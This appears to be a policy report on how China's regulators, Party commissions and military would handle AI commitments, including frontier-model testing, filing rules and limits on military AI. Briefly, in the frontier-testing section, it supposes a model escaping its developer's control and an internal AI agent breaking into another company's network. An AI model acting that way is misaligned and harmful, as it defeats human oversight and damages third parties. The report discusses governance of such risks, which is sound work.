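The 2023 interim measures on generative AI show how these bodies influence each other's rules. The CAC published a draft in April. In July it issued the final version jointly with the NDRC, the Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the National Radio and Television Administration. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) noted that the final title still contained the word "interim". The measures took effect on 15 August (Conventus Law, 2023).

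The final version was much easier for companies to follow.

| Subject | CAC draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Models not offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Explicit exemption for developing or using them |
| Assessment before launch | All public generative AI services | Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee that data are true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve data quality |
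| Prohibited output | Provider must prevent a repeat within three months | Provider must act promptly, with no fixed deadline |
| Users' real identities | Provider must check them | No such requirement |
| Fines under the measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None; other laws may still apply |

The final measures also included new provisions to promote AI, including support for Chinese chips and shared computing resources. These match the work of MIIT, MOST and the NDRC, so those bodies probably pressed for changes. However, the CAC had also received comments from companies and scholars, and in late April the Politburo had called for attention to developing general-purpose AI. The published texts do not show who asked for which change, so they suggest bargaining but do not prove it.

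Despite these concessions, the CAC kept its central role and still runs the filing system. The measures let regulators inspect a provider and ask about its training data and algorithms. But each department supervises AI within its existing responsibilities, so the joint rule did not put any department in charge of the others. The exemption for models that never reach the public remains, and it has become more important as the risks from such models have grown.

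### No general AI law

A general AI law could assign these responsibilities more clearly, but China does not have one. The State Council listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped the specific reference in 2025. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes a clause on AI but adds no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

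Work on a comprehensive AI law has since picked up. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said the government would speed up the legislation, Caixin reported. She also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. Wang gave no date, and a law would still have to go through the legislature. Scholars at several universities have published model laws, but these have no official status.

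*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that binding Chinese rules at least as strong as SB 53, California's frontier model safety law, would make China's appeals for international cooperation more credible. That seems right, because American officials could then point to a specific Chinese duty and ask whether companies were meeting it. For now they would have to rely on rules that different bodies wrote for other purposes.

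### A promise to test every frontier model

If China promised the United States that it would test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release, the tests would show whether a model could break into secure networks, help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

The first task is to define which models the promise covers. Chinese rules mostly classify AI by how people use it, so a chatbot falls under the filing system because it can influence public opinion, not because its model is powerful. For a definition, the CAC could build on its safety frameworks, and MIIT could propose a technical threshold. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in a Chinese standards roadmap about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. MOFCOM's draft catalogue already names some dangerous abilities,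 but only for exports. A definition that bound all these bodies would need a joint rule or a State Council decision.

Ordering the tests would be easier for public services. The CAC could add dangerous capabilities to the assessment it already requires, perhaps with MIIT's help on standards. It could also require new tests after a major upgrade to a frontier model, similar to China's rules on human-like AI services. Those rules require a new security assessment at launch, after a major technical change, and when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to a commentary from the University of Cologne. Chinese authorities have started work on a safety benchmark for large models (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*), but it addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are very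 different from the risk of biological weapons.

The CAC would probably see the results for models that go through its filing system. MIIT, MOST and the security ministries would want them too, but no current rule sets out how the agencies would share them. Outsiders see very few of these results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available at or before launch. Companies may have run private tests, but the United States could not count those as evidence that China was keeping its promise.

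Experts disagree about whether China can stop a release. Trivium China wrote in July that regulators currently had no standard way to block a model before release or decide who can use it. Compliance Week argued that the filing system already gives Beijing control at the point of release. They disagree largely over what counts as a release. The CAC can keep a public chatbot offline, but a developer can publish a model's weights without launching a chatbot in China. MOFCOM might stop the export of a model built specifically to write malicious code. The draft controls would give it much less power over a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking, since open-source releases would receive automatic licences.

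Officials can still put informal pressure on a company. ChinaTalk's contributors expected a developer with an unusually dangerous model to consult regulators before publishing it, for fear of being punished for acting too fast. They also observed that the Chinese company Moonshot had released its powerful Kimi K3 model with no apparent close scrutiny. One contributor saw a 65% chance that Beijing would give ministries and trusted companies access to a Mythos-level model first, while another thought it more likely that the government would keep such a model secret. Beijing may also adopt "tiered governance" for open-weight models, treating some more strictly than others, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*. Informal pressure might work well, but a foreign government could not easily check that officials had used it.

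Models that stay inside a company are the largest gap. The 2023 measures exempt them, and export controls do not apply unless the technology leaves China. MOST's ethics rules might cover some of the research, but they do not require tests for dangerous capabilities. The police could investigate if an internal agent broke into another company's network, but only after the damage was done. A promise to test models "before release" would not cover these systems, so negotiators would have to mention internal use explicitly.

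The CAC could therefore deliver part of this promise fairly quickly, for chatbots and similar services open to the Chinese public. For open weights and internal models, the government would need new rules, and either several bodies would have to accept them or the leadership would have to impose them.

The table compares what each body could do within its own field.

| Body | Power to sign | Power to enforce | Power to verify |
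|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Agreements on public AI services and online incidents | Strong for public services; weak for open weights and internal models | Holds filing records and can inspect providers, but has no routine for showing foreigners the results |
| MIIT | Agreements on standards, telecoms and industry | Telecom licences, compulsory standards and funding | Receives reports of security flaws; limits on sharing them abroad |
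| MOST | Research and ethics agreements | Research policy and ethics review | Weak, because institutions mostly review themselves |
| NDRC | Agreements on planning and infrastructure | Project approvals and public investment | Has data on large computing projects, but not on what companies train there |
| MOFCOM | Trade and export-control agreements | Export bans, licences and registration | Has export records, but no test results |
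| Ministry of Public Security | Police cooperation | Strong in criminal cases | Could share evidence from investigations |
| Ministry of State Security | Unlikely to sign a public AI agreement | Strong on secrecy and espionage | Could block access for foreign inspectors |

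## The Communist Party commissions above the ministries

If the CAC, MIIT and MOST cannot agree on how to test frontier models, a Party commission can settle the dispute. Its chair is usually Xi or another member of the Politburo's Standing Committee, so no minister can ignore the result. This authority makes the commissions attractive partners for a foreign government, but they seldom meet foreigners or publish anything. For most AI decisions, outsiders cannot show that a commission took part.

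### How a commission works

The senior leaders and ministry heads on a commission meet only a few times a year, while a permanent office prepares their decisions and follows up on them. Some of these offices are inside a ministry. A 2018 reorganisation encouraged joint offices for Party and government bodies with similar duties, according to *CCP Central Committee Publishes Plan for Deepening the Reform*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

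The Party has never published an official list of its commissions. China Brief's *Divergent Implications for Xi’s Power From New Party Regulations* reproduced an unofficial list of ten commissions from the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike and found that Xi headed five. The list omits the National Security Commission, which Xi has chaired since 2014.

The Science and Technology Commission is the easiest to trace, because ministries and local governments mention it in their documents. *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (Goodrich, 2024) uses these documents to work out its routine. Ministries report to the commission's office twice a year on their research projects. The office reviews the main national research programme with the Ministry of Finance, and sends members reports on scientific developments in China and abroad. It approved at least one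 new laboratory, in Xinjiang, to work on reaching very deep oil. The full commission apparently meets about once a quarter, and a smaller standing group can probably handle business in between.

Other bodies often publish a commission's decisions in their own documents. The Ministry of Finance, for instance, published rules on central funding for local science and disclosed that the commission had approved them. Without that disclosure, readers would have assumed the rules were the ministry's own work. Provinces have similar commissions, which pass the same priorities on to local officials.

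A commission has no legal means of enforcing its decisions, as China Brief noted. It cannot fine a company or withdraw a licence, so a ministry has to do that. The commission's authority is over officials, whose promotions the Party controls.

China's rules on open government information apply to government bodies, not the Party, so the Party can decide how much to publish. The Party created the Science and Technology Commission in March 2023 but did not reveal who chaired it until June 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*.

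On 30 June 2025 the Politburo reviewed rules for all such commissions. Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025) reports that the commissions should plan, discuss and oversee major tasks, but "avoid taking over others' functions or overstepping boundaries". A Tsinghua University researcher, quoted in the Hong Kong press and then in the newsletter Sinocism, saw the rules as complementing the 2020 rules for the Central Committee and Politburo. China Brief offered two political readings, that Xi was tightening his control or that other leaders were binding him to procedure. Under either reading, ministries keep their own functions.

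### The Cyberspace Affairs Commission

Cai Qi chairs this commission, as Xi once did. Cai is a member of the Standing Committee and also runs the Central Committee's General Office, which manages the leadership's documents and meetings. Nobody had held those two positions at once since the Mao era.

The commission's office is the CAC under another name. It issued the 2023 generative AI measures as the CAC, a government regulator. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) shows that it used its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, when it joined MIIT and six other bodies in a December 2025 plan for AI in manufacturing. The use of the Party name does not prove that Cai or the other members discussed the plan. The commission's involvement is clearer in December 2021, when the commission itself issued a national plan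 for digital technology, including AI, for the years to 2025.

### The Science and Technology Commission

The Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission to lead science policy directly, and abolished four older leading groups at the same time. The commission chooses national research priorities and major projects, according to CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023). The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, a panel of experts, now works under it.

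The Central Science and Technology Commission is chaired by Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and Politburo Standing Committee member who spent nearly two decades in materials research and science administration. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) serves as the commission's office. Sheehan's 2026 guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, says the minister, Yin Hejun, directs that office.

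As of September 2024, Goodrich had found almost no public references linking the commission to AI, but he was nearly certain it worked on AI in private. China now has a national AI "megaproject", a large state research programme that funds work on systems such as AI agents for scientific discovery. The commission probably approved it, since its mandate includes choosing such projects.

### The Foreign Affairs and National Security Commissions

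Xi chairs the Foreign Affairs Commission. Wang Yi directs its office and is also foreign minister and a Politburo member, so he can prepare a policy for the Party and carry it out for the state. The office was part of the Geneva delegation, which is the clearest public sign that it works on AI. The commission itself has made no publicly known decision on AI.

The National Security Commission is even more secretive. Xi chairs it, and when it met in May 2023 his deputies were Premier Li Qiang, the legislature's head Zhao Leji and Cai Qi. The meeting called for better governance of the security of data and AI, but the public summary did not set a test, a deadline or a duty for any company.

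In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His proposal fits what the commission wanted three years earlier, but this is weak evidence that the commission asked for it, because many Chinese officials were making similar demands by 2026.

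### The Politburo's session on AI

The Politburo and its Standing Committee have authority over all the commissions. The Politburo also holds study sessions, at which an expert lectures on one subject and Xi, the general secretary, gives a speech. According to ChinaTalk, the sessions last about two hours and the general secretary decides which topics get one.

The Politburo's study session of 25 April 2025 was its second on AI, after one in October 2018. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. According to CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi then asked for breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software, wider use of AI in industry, and more public support through taxes and government purchasing. He also spoke of "unprecedented risks" and asked for faster work on laws, technology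 monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. The most extensive public account of his remarks is a Xinhua report, as DigiChina's *Forum* noted, so any disagreement at the session remains unknown.

Some of what Xi asked for followed quickly. The "AI Plus" plan and the CAC's second safety framework both appeared later that year. But the AI law dropped out of the State Council's plans that same year, although Xi had asked for faster lawmaking. Other bodies evidently have considerable room to decide how and when to respond to a Politburo speech.

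AI came up again in November 2025, at a session on controlling the internet. Xi appeared to see AI more as an aid to the Party's control than as a threat to it, according to the introduction to CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025).

### The case that commissions decide AI policy

Sheehan writes that real political power lies with the Party, and that every ministry involved in AI reports to a Party commission. The commissions can approve projects and spending, and two of them have offices inside the bodies that regulate AI and fund research. On this view, by the time a minister signs an AI rule, more senior people have already settled it.

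The history of Chinese AI policy gives this view some support, because it includes changes of direction across the ministries that no single ministry could have made. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how policy has moved between control and growth since top leaders took a close interest in AI in 2017, depending on how they judged China's economy and technological position. After ChatGPT appeared, leaders worried about the American lead and put more weight on growth. They apparently put the NDRC in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government, and within months the generative AI measures had become much easier for companies to follow.

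But "top leaders" could mean a commission, the Politburo, its Standing Committee or Xi alone. The evidence that a commission was involved is much stronger for some documented decisions than for others.

| Decision | Who published it | Evidence that a commission took part |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on combining AI with the real economy, March 2019 | State media reported the decision | Direct: the Commission for Deepening Reform, which Xi chairs, approved them |
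| Digital technology plan, including AI, December 2021 | Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Direct: the plan is in its own name |
| Ethics review of sensitive AI research, 2021–2023 | Party and State Council offices, then MOST and nine other bodies | Direct for the policy: the Commission for Deepening Reform approved it |
| Call for better AI security governance, May 2023 | State media | Direct, but only for a general aim: the National Security Commission made the call |
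| NDRC's role as AI coordinator, from 2023 | Nobody | Attributed to "top leadership"; no commission identified |
| "AI Plus" plan, August 2025 | State Council | None public |
| Plan for AI in manufacturing, December 2025 | MIIT, the CAC and six other bodies | Only the Party name of the CAC |
| National AI megaproject | The project's own office | Inferred from the Science and Technology Commission's mandate |

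Two of the best-documented cases come from the Commission for Deepening Reform, which has no special responsibility for AI, so anyone who watched only the four commissions most closely connected with AI would have missed them.

Official wording can also make a commission's role look firmer than it is. Chinese policy documents often open with a promise to carry out the decisions of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. Guidelines on using large models in government offices, translated by CSET, include such a promise. The phrase shows political loyalty and may refer to a real instruction, but it does not identify the body that gave it.

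### The case for the ministries

Almost all of China's AI regulations have come from the ministries, the CAC and the NDRC. More senior bodies provide political direction and approval, but Sheehan finds that they rarely deal with detailed requirements. Their approval may be decisive even for rules they did not help write.

The 2023 ethics rules are one example of this division of labour. In December 2021 the Commission for Deepening Reform approved a general policy on ethics in science, which the offices of the Central Committee and the State Council published in March 2022. That policy required ethics committees for sensitive AI research. MOST and the other ministries then decided in the 2023 rules which projects would face the strictest review.

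Hosting a commission's office does not guarantee that a ministry will get its way either. MOST led the early work on ethics, but MIIT led the later AI ethics regulation. In 2024, parts of the bureaucracy competed to control China's planned AI safety institute. Sheehan heard that the resulting association came under the NDRC, which hosts none of the four commissions' offices.

Some of the ideas in China's AI rules also come from outside the leadership. A Carnegie Endowment series (2023) traced terms and requirements in three sets of rules to academics, officials and journalists. Controlling information was a central aim of all three, which is consistent with a priority set by the leadership, but much of the content came from elsewhere.

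The State Council also gives direction. Premier Li Qiang led its own study session on AI in February 2026 and called for a comprehensive push in innovation, industry and applications, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). So a ministry that is clearly following orders may have received them from the premier.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the Party leadership sets the priorities and can overrule any ministry, while ministries write most of the requirements that companies face. It is less clear how often a commission, rather than the Politburo or the State Council, makes the larger choices. The commissions publish so little that they may be involved even when no record shows it.

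A commission could probably settle whether the CAC or MIIT takes charge of the promised tests of frontier models. It would be much less likely to choose the test questions or the passing score. A foreign government would therefore need a higher-level decision on who runs the tests, but would have to work patiently with regulators on what the tests contain and how they are scored.

### Reaching a commission from outside

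Foreign visitors often meet a commission's leader under a different title. In January 2026 Ding addressed a national science conference as the commission's director, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026). In October he discussed AI governance with Tim Cook and other members of a Tsinghua University advisory board. Xinhua's report, *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), gave his government and Standing Committee titles but not his commission post.

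He Lifeng, a vice-premier, also runs the office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. American trade negotiators have therefore been dealing with the head of a Party commission's office for some time, though his authority in that role is over economic policy.

Wang Yi is the main exception. When he met American participants in a political dialogue on 13 November 2026, Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets U.S. representatives attending political dialogue* (2026) identified him as director of the Foreign Affairs Commission's office. The title was natural because that commission deals with foreign policy. Sheehan would welcome other commissions at the AI talks because he thinks they hold real political power.

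Until that happens, American officials can reach the commissions through their offices. MOST is a sensible place to send evidence about where AI is heading, because its staff circulate reports to Ding and the other members of his commission. The CAC can reach Cai Qi directly and knows more about testing models than MOST does, but it has little experience of negotiating with foreign officials. Neither route lets the Americans hear the commissions' discussions, so if a Chinese delegation returns from a break with a new position, the Americans may never learn whether a commission changed it.

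The commissions cannot commit China on their own, because the treaty law gives them no power to sign and they rely on ministries to enforce their decisions. They could order a regulator to share test results with the United States, but the regulator would need the technical staff to produce results worth sharing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has institutions that combine model testing, national security authority, diplomacy and access to top leaders. The United States would therefore have a similar problem putting together a delegation.

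### Civilian and military AI

Foreign negotiators would benefit most from a commission that could decide on civilian and military AI together. One may already exist for research. The 2023 reform plan made the Science and Technology Commission responsible for coordinating military and civilian technology development. IGCC (2025), a research institute at the University of California, described an effort to integrate the military and civilian systems that went further than China's earlier policy of "military-civil fusion". A 2026 guide for applicants to the AI megaproject lists much wider use of AI in national defence among the programme's aims.

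These documents concern the development of technology. They do not show that Ding's commission can tell the PLA how to use AI systems, and Goodrich could not establish what part the commission plays even in overseeing military research. The National Security Commission could more plausibly make such decisions, because China's official concept of national security covers both military affairs and AI. But no public record shows it setting rules for the armed forces' use of AI.

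The claim that no commission covers both fields is therefore too broad when applied to research. It still fits what is known about operations, where Xi is the only known link between the two.

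## The military's separate chain of command

The officers who run China's missile forces take their orders from the Central Military Commission (CMC). No diplomat or civilian minister sits on the CMC, and neither does the premier. If Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed a promise that no AI system would launch a Chinese nuclear weapon, those officers would still wait for an order from the CMC before acting on it.

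### Why diplomats cannot commit the army

On paper, China has two Central Military Commissions, one belonging to the Party and one to the state. They have the same members except for a few months after each Party congress, according to *Managing the PLA's Military Diplomacy* (Sbragia and Allen, 2022). The state commission has the same constitutional standing as the State Council, so a decision by the premier and his ministers does not bind the army.

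The chairman also has more power over the CMC than a chair usually has over a committee. Under the "chairman responsibility system", Xi personally has final authority over military decisions. The CMC adopted this system in its working rules in November 2012, and the Party added it to its constitution in 2017.

A Foreign Ministry negotiator has to ask the PLA for a position before the talks start. Suppose the officers reply that a proposed clause on armed drones would reveal too much about Chinese weapons. A vice-premier could settle such a dispute between the Foreign Ministry and MIIT, but not one with the PLA, so the diplomat must persuade the officers, drop the clause or get the question to Xi.

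### The defence ministry and the cooperation office

The minister of national defence used to owe much of his influence to a seat on the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the troops. Dong Jun, an admiral who became minister in December 2023, did not receive a seat, and the minister still has none. An American defence secretary who meets his Chinese counterpart is therefore talking to someone outside the CMC.

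The minister may have some influence through the Party's Foreign Affairs Commission. Sbragia and Allen described him in 2022 as its only uniformed PLA representative. That seat would let him raise the PLA's objections before diplomats took a proposal abroad, but it would not let him promise that the PLA would comply.

The CMC's Office for International Military Cooperation does most of the routine work with foreign armed forces. The defence ministry has an office of the same name, and Sbragia and Allen concluded that the two are probably a single organisation. If so, foreigners who deal with the ministry's office are already in contact with CMC staff, though not with commanders.

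Part of this office works on arms control, and one of its bureaus oversees China's duties under the treaty banning chemical weapons. That treaty allows international inspectors to visit declared sites, so the PLA has some experience of carrying out an agreement that outsiders can check. An AI agreement would be much harder to inspect, because a unit can replace a weapon's software the day after the inspectors leave.

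The office is weak because of its low rank. In 1998 the army raised the office's predecessor to the grade of corps leader, which let it deal with its counterpart in the Foreign Ministry as an equal. The research firm Exovera (2024) lists the office at the same grade, thirteenth among the 15 bodies under the CMC. The Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, and the Equipment Development Department, which manages weapons programmes, are both two grades higher. The office can therefore pass on an American question about autonomous drones, but it cannot make either department answer.

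The military talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 were at a still lower level. Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of the office's bureau for the Americas and Oceania, met a Pentagon official responsible for China, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). They discussed crisis communication, and neither government's account mentions AI. A defence ministry spokesperson later said the two sides had discussed how to carry out the presidents' consensus, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Wang could explain the PLA's position and take proposals home, but an officer of his rank could not accept a limit on Chinese weapons.

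More senior officers sometimes lead such meetings. Lieutenant General Shao Yuanming, a deputy chief of the Joint Staff Department, chaired defence talks with Britain and France in January 2022. His department would be a better counterpart on military AI because it is closer to operations, but Sbragia and Allen could not determine how much it manages the PLA's foreign relations.

### The commission after the purges

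The CMC had seven members after the Party congress of October 2022. Xi has since removed five of them.

| Member in October 2022 | Post at the time, or soon after | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Remains |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026; expelled from the Party and the military in September 2026 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expelled in October 2025 |
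| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from March 2023 | Lost his post in October 2023; expelled in June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026; expelled in September 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspended in November 2024; expelled in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of military discipline | Vice-chairman since October 2025 |

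China removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state Central Military Commission (CMC) on 28 August 2026, leaving two active members, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The Politburo approved the CMC's reports on their cases on 21 September, the day after the AI dialogue in New York. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) mentioned serious violations of discipline and law but gave no details. On 29 October the Central Committee elected Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. He was still the only CMC member besides Xi, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

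With these removals, the Americans lost their most senior contacts in the PLA. Liu Zhenli spoke by video with the top American general, Charles Q. Brown, in December 2023. Zhang Youxia received Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, in Beijing in August 2024. The PLA may have lost whatever the two officers learned about American concerns. Their successors have good reason to be cautious with foreigners while investigators are examining senior officers' careers, although no public evidence links the purges to contacts with Americans.

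Acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many senior posts below the CMC in August 2026, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). Observers had to identify the new theatre commanders from their insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026). These officers command Chinese forces in whole regions, so an American admiral trying to contact one after an accident with an autonomous ship might first have to find out who held the post.

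The purges have left so few senior generals that Xi probably faces less resistance if he wants to commit the army to an agreement. But he also has fewer experienced people to tell him what an agreement would mean for Chinese weapons, and Zhang Shengmin made his career in political and disciplinary posts, not in operations. The November talks in Washington went ahead despite the turnover, so the routine channel seems to have survived better than the senior one.

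### The bodies that develop, buy and use military AI

Several parts of the PLA work on AI. The Equipment Development Department oversees major weapons programmes and purchasing. The CMC has its own Science and Technology Commission, which is separate from the Party commission that Ding Xuexiang chairs. NDU Press (2019) describes the CMC commission's job as guiding defence research and promoting cooperation with civilian institutions. The Academy of Military Sciences studies how to fight with new technology and has research centres for AI and unmanned systems. The army, navy, air force and Rocket Force also buy their own equipment.

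Purchasing records give some idea of what the PLA wants from AI. Researchers at CSET found 343 AI-related contracts in the records from 2020. Autonomous vehicles were the largest group, and others covered intelligence analysis, maintenance and simulation. Many of the suppliers were civilian companies. PLA purchasing notices from 2025 mention DeepSeek's models. The records are incomplete because the PLA does not publish its most secret purchases.

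Civilian regulators have little control over military AI, even when civilian companies build it. A model built only for the PLA would not go through the CAC's filing system, which covers public services. If a company adapted a public chatbot for military planning, the CAC might have test results for the original model but would have no authority over how officers used the new version.

It is also unclear who sets the PLA's internal rules for AI. A published Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. China has published nothing equivalent. The PLA may have strict rules that it keeps secret, but foreign governments cannot check whether it follows them.

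### Nuclear command, autonomous weapons and decision support

A promise to keep "military AI" under human control could apply to very different systems. How many people would have to agree to it, and how hard it would be to check, depend on which systems the negotiators mean.

Nuclear command covers the systems that detect an attack, advise leaders and transmit an order to launch. Biden and Xi's statement in Lima addressed only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If an AI system mistook a satellite launch for an incoming missile and reported that Chinese leaders had eight minutes to respond, a human would still make that decision, but based on a false warning. A stronger agreement would also have to limit AI in early warning, which would involve some of the most secret equipment either country has.

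Autonomous weapons can choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Limits on them would affect designers as well as commanders. If China promised that an operator could always stop an attack, the Equipment Development Department would have to require a reliable communications link or some other way to interrupt the weapon. Commanders might object that an enemy could jam the link, since the risk of jamming is one of the main military reasons for wanting autonomy.

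Decision-support software sorts intelligence, proposes targets or compares plans, and leaves the choice to an officer. It may be the hardest of these uses to limit, even though it sounds the least dangerous. An officer who has twenty seconds to approve each target on a computer's list is formally in control but has no time to check anything. Many units can buy or adapt such software, and the same program may also schedule repairs.

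China has published no procedure for approving limits of this kind. The table infers the likely approvals from what each body does.

| Use of AI | Example of a limit | Who would probably have to approve it | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | No AI system may order a launch | Xi and the CMC | The Joint Staff Department, the Rocket Force and the other nuclear forces |
| Autonomous weapons | An operator must be able to stop an attack | Xi and the CMC, after advice from the Equipment Development and Joint Staff departments | Weapons designers, the services and theatre commands |
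| Decision support | An officer must review the evidence before approving a target | The CMC, probably on a proposal from the Joint Staff Department | Theatre commands and individual units |

A treaty on any of these would also need the State Council, and perhaps a vote in the legislature. A ban on letting AI order a nuclear launch would be the easiest to put into effect, because few people and systems are involved and Xi could order it directly. But the Americans could hardly verify it, since neither country would let the other examine its nuclear command system. Even Xi would struggle to know whether every unit was complying with limits on AI decision support.

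### Whether the army has acted alone

American officials have sometimes suspected that the PLA acts without telling China's political leaders. If that were common, even a promise from Xi would be less reliable. The usual evidence is two weapons tests, both of which took place while Hu Jintao was president and CMC chairman.

On 11 January 2007 a Chinese missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite and scattered thousands of pieces of debris. The Foreign Ministry took 12 days to confirm the test. Stephen Hadley, then the US national security adviser, suggested that Hu Jintao might not have known about it. The delay gives some support to this suggestion. So does the damage the test did to China's diplomacy, since Chinese diplomats had been campaigning for years for a treaty against weapons in space.

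But a missile programme of this kind takes years of funding and approvals, and American intelligence had observed earlier tests of the same system. Hu led the body that supervised the programme. Chen Bingde, the general in charge of weapons development at the time of the test, was promoted to chief of the general staff later in 2007, which would have been unlikely if he had deceived Hu. It seems more likely that Hu approved the test, perhaps without thinking much about the debris, and that nobody prepared the diplomats. That would be a serious failure of coordination, but not disobedience by the army.

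The second test came exactly four years later, on 11 January 2011, when China's new J-20 stealth fighter made its first publicly known flight hours before US Defense Secretary Robert Gates met Hu in Beijing. Gates asked about it, and American officials said Hu and the civilians around him seemed surprised. Hu told Gates the flight had nothing to do with the visit. A few days later, Gates spoke of signs of a disconnect between China's military and civilian leaders.

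Hu's surprise in the meeting is weak evidence that he had lost control of the programme, however, because he could have known about the aircraft without knowing which day it would fly. Photographs of the J-20 on a runway had been circulating on Chinese websites for about two weeks, and the censors had left many of them online. Someone in the PLA may have chosen the date to embarrass Gates, or the engineers may simply have been ready. Hu could still have been in control in either case. The episode does suggest that the officers who knew the date either did not tell the people preparing his meeting or did not see why it mattered.

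Xi has tightened control of the PLA since then. In 2021 he signed regulations on international military cooperation, which were meant to coordinate the PLA's foreign contacts more closely and clarify who was responsible for them. But there have still been surprises. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, Biden said that Xi had not known where it was. The PLA could cause a similar problem by testing a swarm of autonomous drones during talks on military AI.

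The Foreign Ministry held the arms-control talks of 2023 and 2024, and in July 2024 it announced their suspension over American arms sales to Taiwan. Sun Xiaobo's meeting in Washington on 6 November 2023 was the first of its kind in almost five years. The American side, led by Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart, wanted more openness about China's growing nuclear forces and suggested practical steps to reduce the risk of war. American officials later said China had given no substantive response.

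The PLA may have blocked progress. The diplomats had no authority to disclose anything about missiles or warheads, and the PLA had little reason to help them. The published summaries of the meeting name no Chinese officer. Obstruction by the PLA could explain why the American proposals went unanswered, but it does not explain the suspension very well.

The suspension looks more like a decision by the leadership to put pressure on Washington. In November 2024, days after Biden and Xi met in Lima, China's defence minister refused to meet the US defence secretary (Robertson 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). China again blamed arms sales to Taiwan. It had also cancelled military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then US House speaker, visited the island. Sbragia and Allen observed that Beijing often gives up stable military relations to show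 displeasure. Since China has used diplomatic and military channels in the same way, the leadership probably decided on the suspension, whatever the PLA thought of the talks.

### China's positions on military AI

Diplomats have also presented nearly all of China's public positions on military AI. Li Song, the ambassador for disarmament, submitted the first proposal for regulating military AI on 13 December 2021 in Geneva, according to Xinhua (2021). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) urged countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, to keep weapons under human control, and to try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also recommended that governments sort military AI into tiers, regulate some uses more strictly than others, and avoid using technology too early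 if it could cause serious harm.

Several of these ideas would constrain the PLA if China applied them at home. A rule that people must be able to suspend any weapon would affect designs that keep fighting after they lose contact with their operators. But the paper addresses "countries" in general and contains no commitment about Chinese forces. It does not mention nuclear weapons, set out what belongs in each tier or propose a way to check compliance.

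China's position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons is similarly flexible. In a working paper, China (2022) argued that governments should balance humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defense development", and that AI could reduce casualties. It separated unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, and kept the unacceptable category close to its narrow definition of 2018. In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the United Nations that it supported negotiating a binding agreement on such weapons "when the conditions are mature". This condition lets China support a treaty in principle indefinitely without agreeing to start negotiations.

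China's choices at the summits on responsible military AI follow a similar pattern. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, Tan Jian, the Chinese ambassador to the Netherlands, warned against using AI to seek military dominance and said countries should work through the United Nations. China endorsed the call to action issued there, but it did not endorse the document from the 2024 Seoul summit or the declaration from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries at the third summit, 35 signed the declaration. The United States also did not sign.

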